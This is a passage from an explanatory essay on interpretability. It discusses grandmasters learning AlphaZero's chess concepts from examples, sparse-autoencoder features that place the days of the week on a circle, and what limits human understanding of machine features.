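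Four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles, each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never gave them a label for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

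Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. But the counts in the paper imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across the concepts, so the gain is less certain than the reported error suggests.

It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, and seeing a dozen of its solutions may have taught them to look for slow, counterintuitive moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think that grandmasters already look for such moves. Testing the grandmasters on a concept they had not been taught would have helped to settle the question. The researchers did run a similar control on the networks, which learned a concept faster from positions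 that illustrated it than from random ones.

The researchers call their study a small proof of concept, but it suggests that people can start to learn a machine's concept from examples before anyone has named it. Verbal descriptions were much less helpful; the researchers describe one concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which would hardly help anyone find the right move. They point out that any description in ordinary language will resemble existing concepts, and that a truly new concept may need its own term.

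The result fits the premise that people understand new things through concepts they already have. World champions know an unusually large number of chess concepts, and a beginner shown the same solutions would probably have learned very little.

### Days of the week on a circle

Sometimes a feature is hard to name because it is only one part of a larger structure. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE features that pointed in similar directions and plotted the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the plot for one group showed the days of the week around a circle in calendar order.

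Suppose Monday is day 0, Tuesday is day 1 and so on, and day *d* lies on the circle at an angle of 2π*d*/7. An SAE feature that points towards angle θ might then have the activity

$$f_\theta(d) = \max\!\big(0,\ \cos(2\pi d/7 - \theta)\big).$$

A feature that points at Monday has activity 1 on Monday, 0.62 on Sunday and Tuesday, and 0 on the other days. A labeller who reads the strongest examples will call it "Monday" and may dismiss the activity on Sunday and Tuesday as noise.

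A feature can look meaningful only because a common word exists for it. One that points halfway between Saturday and Sunday on the circle has an activity of 0.90 on both, 0.22 on Friday and Monday, and 0 otherwise. The label "weekend" fits it well and suggests that the model separates work from leisure. An SAE trained with another seed might have a feature halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, with exactly the same pattern of activity around those days. No common word covers just those two days, so a labeller might call that feature polysemantic, even though the two pairs are equivalent on the circle.

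Bhalla, Fel and colleagues call this tiling, because each feature covers one stretch of a curve (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026). They also found curved arrangements for temperature, age and colour. They warn that someone who reads the features one at a time may find no meaning or a false one. They suggest that tiling may explain some of the differences between SAEs trained with different seeds, since the same curve can be divided in many ways.

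The whole arrangement is easy to describe in ordinary words, as "the day of the week, in calendar order around a circle", but the labeller needed to look at the features together to see it.

Even the word "circle" can mislead, because it suggests that a point between Monday and Tuesday means something, such as late on Monday. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and found that clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much.

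Gupta and colleagues then changed the activations while the model predicted when a train would leave. Moving the activations halfway to the next day around the circle changed the predicted time by about a minute at most. A change of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane, taken from the difference between late and early times, moved it by one to two hours. Sentences expressing uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", mostly moved the activations towards the centre along the line for one of those days, rather than into the gap between them. The researchers conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. They acknowledge that weekdays are separate to begin with, so temperature or colour might behave differently.

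Engels and colleagues showed that changing a day's position on the circle changes the answer to questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, although the circle suggests that the model counts forward by moving round it. When they copied the intermediate result for such questions into ordinary sums, the model gave the expected total, or that total plus 100, in more than 60 per cent of cases. The findings are compatible if the circle records which day or month the question names and the model does the addition elsewhere.

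### Missing words and missing understanding

The objection is a good reason not to label a feature with the nearest familiar word, but it is not a reason to give up human understanding as a goal. "Weekend" would misdescribe part of the circle, and a reader who took "lack" in its ordinary sense would not expect short answers. Yet people worked out how the days of the week were arranged by studying several features together and intervening on them, and they could then explain the arrangement in plain English. The grandmasters also seem to have learned something from examples alone.

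Some features may still be beyond anyone's understanding. The chess concepts had passed a strict filter for teachability, and the players were among the best in the world, so their success is weak evidence that people could learn a typical feature. Nobody has shown that people can learn to see the image patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. For a feature like that, a number and a set of examples would be more accurate than a familiar word that doesn't fit.
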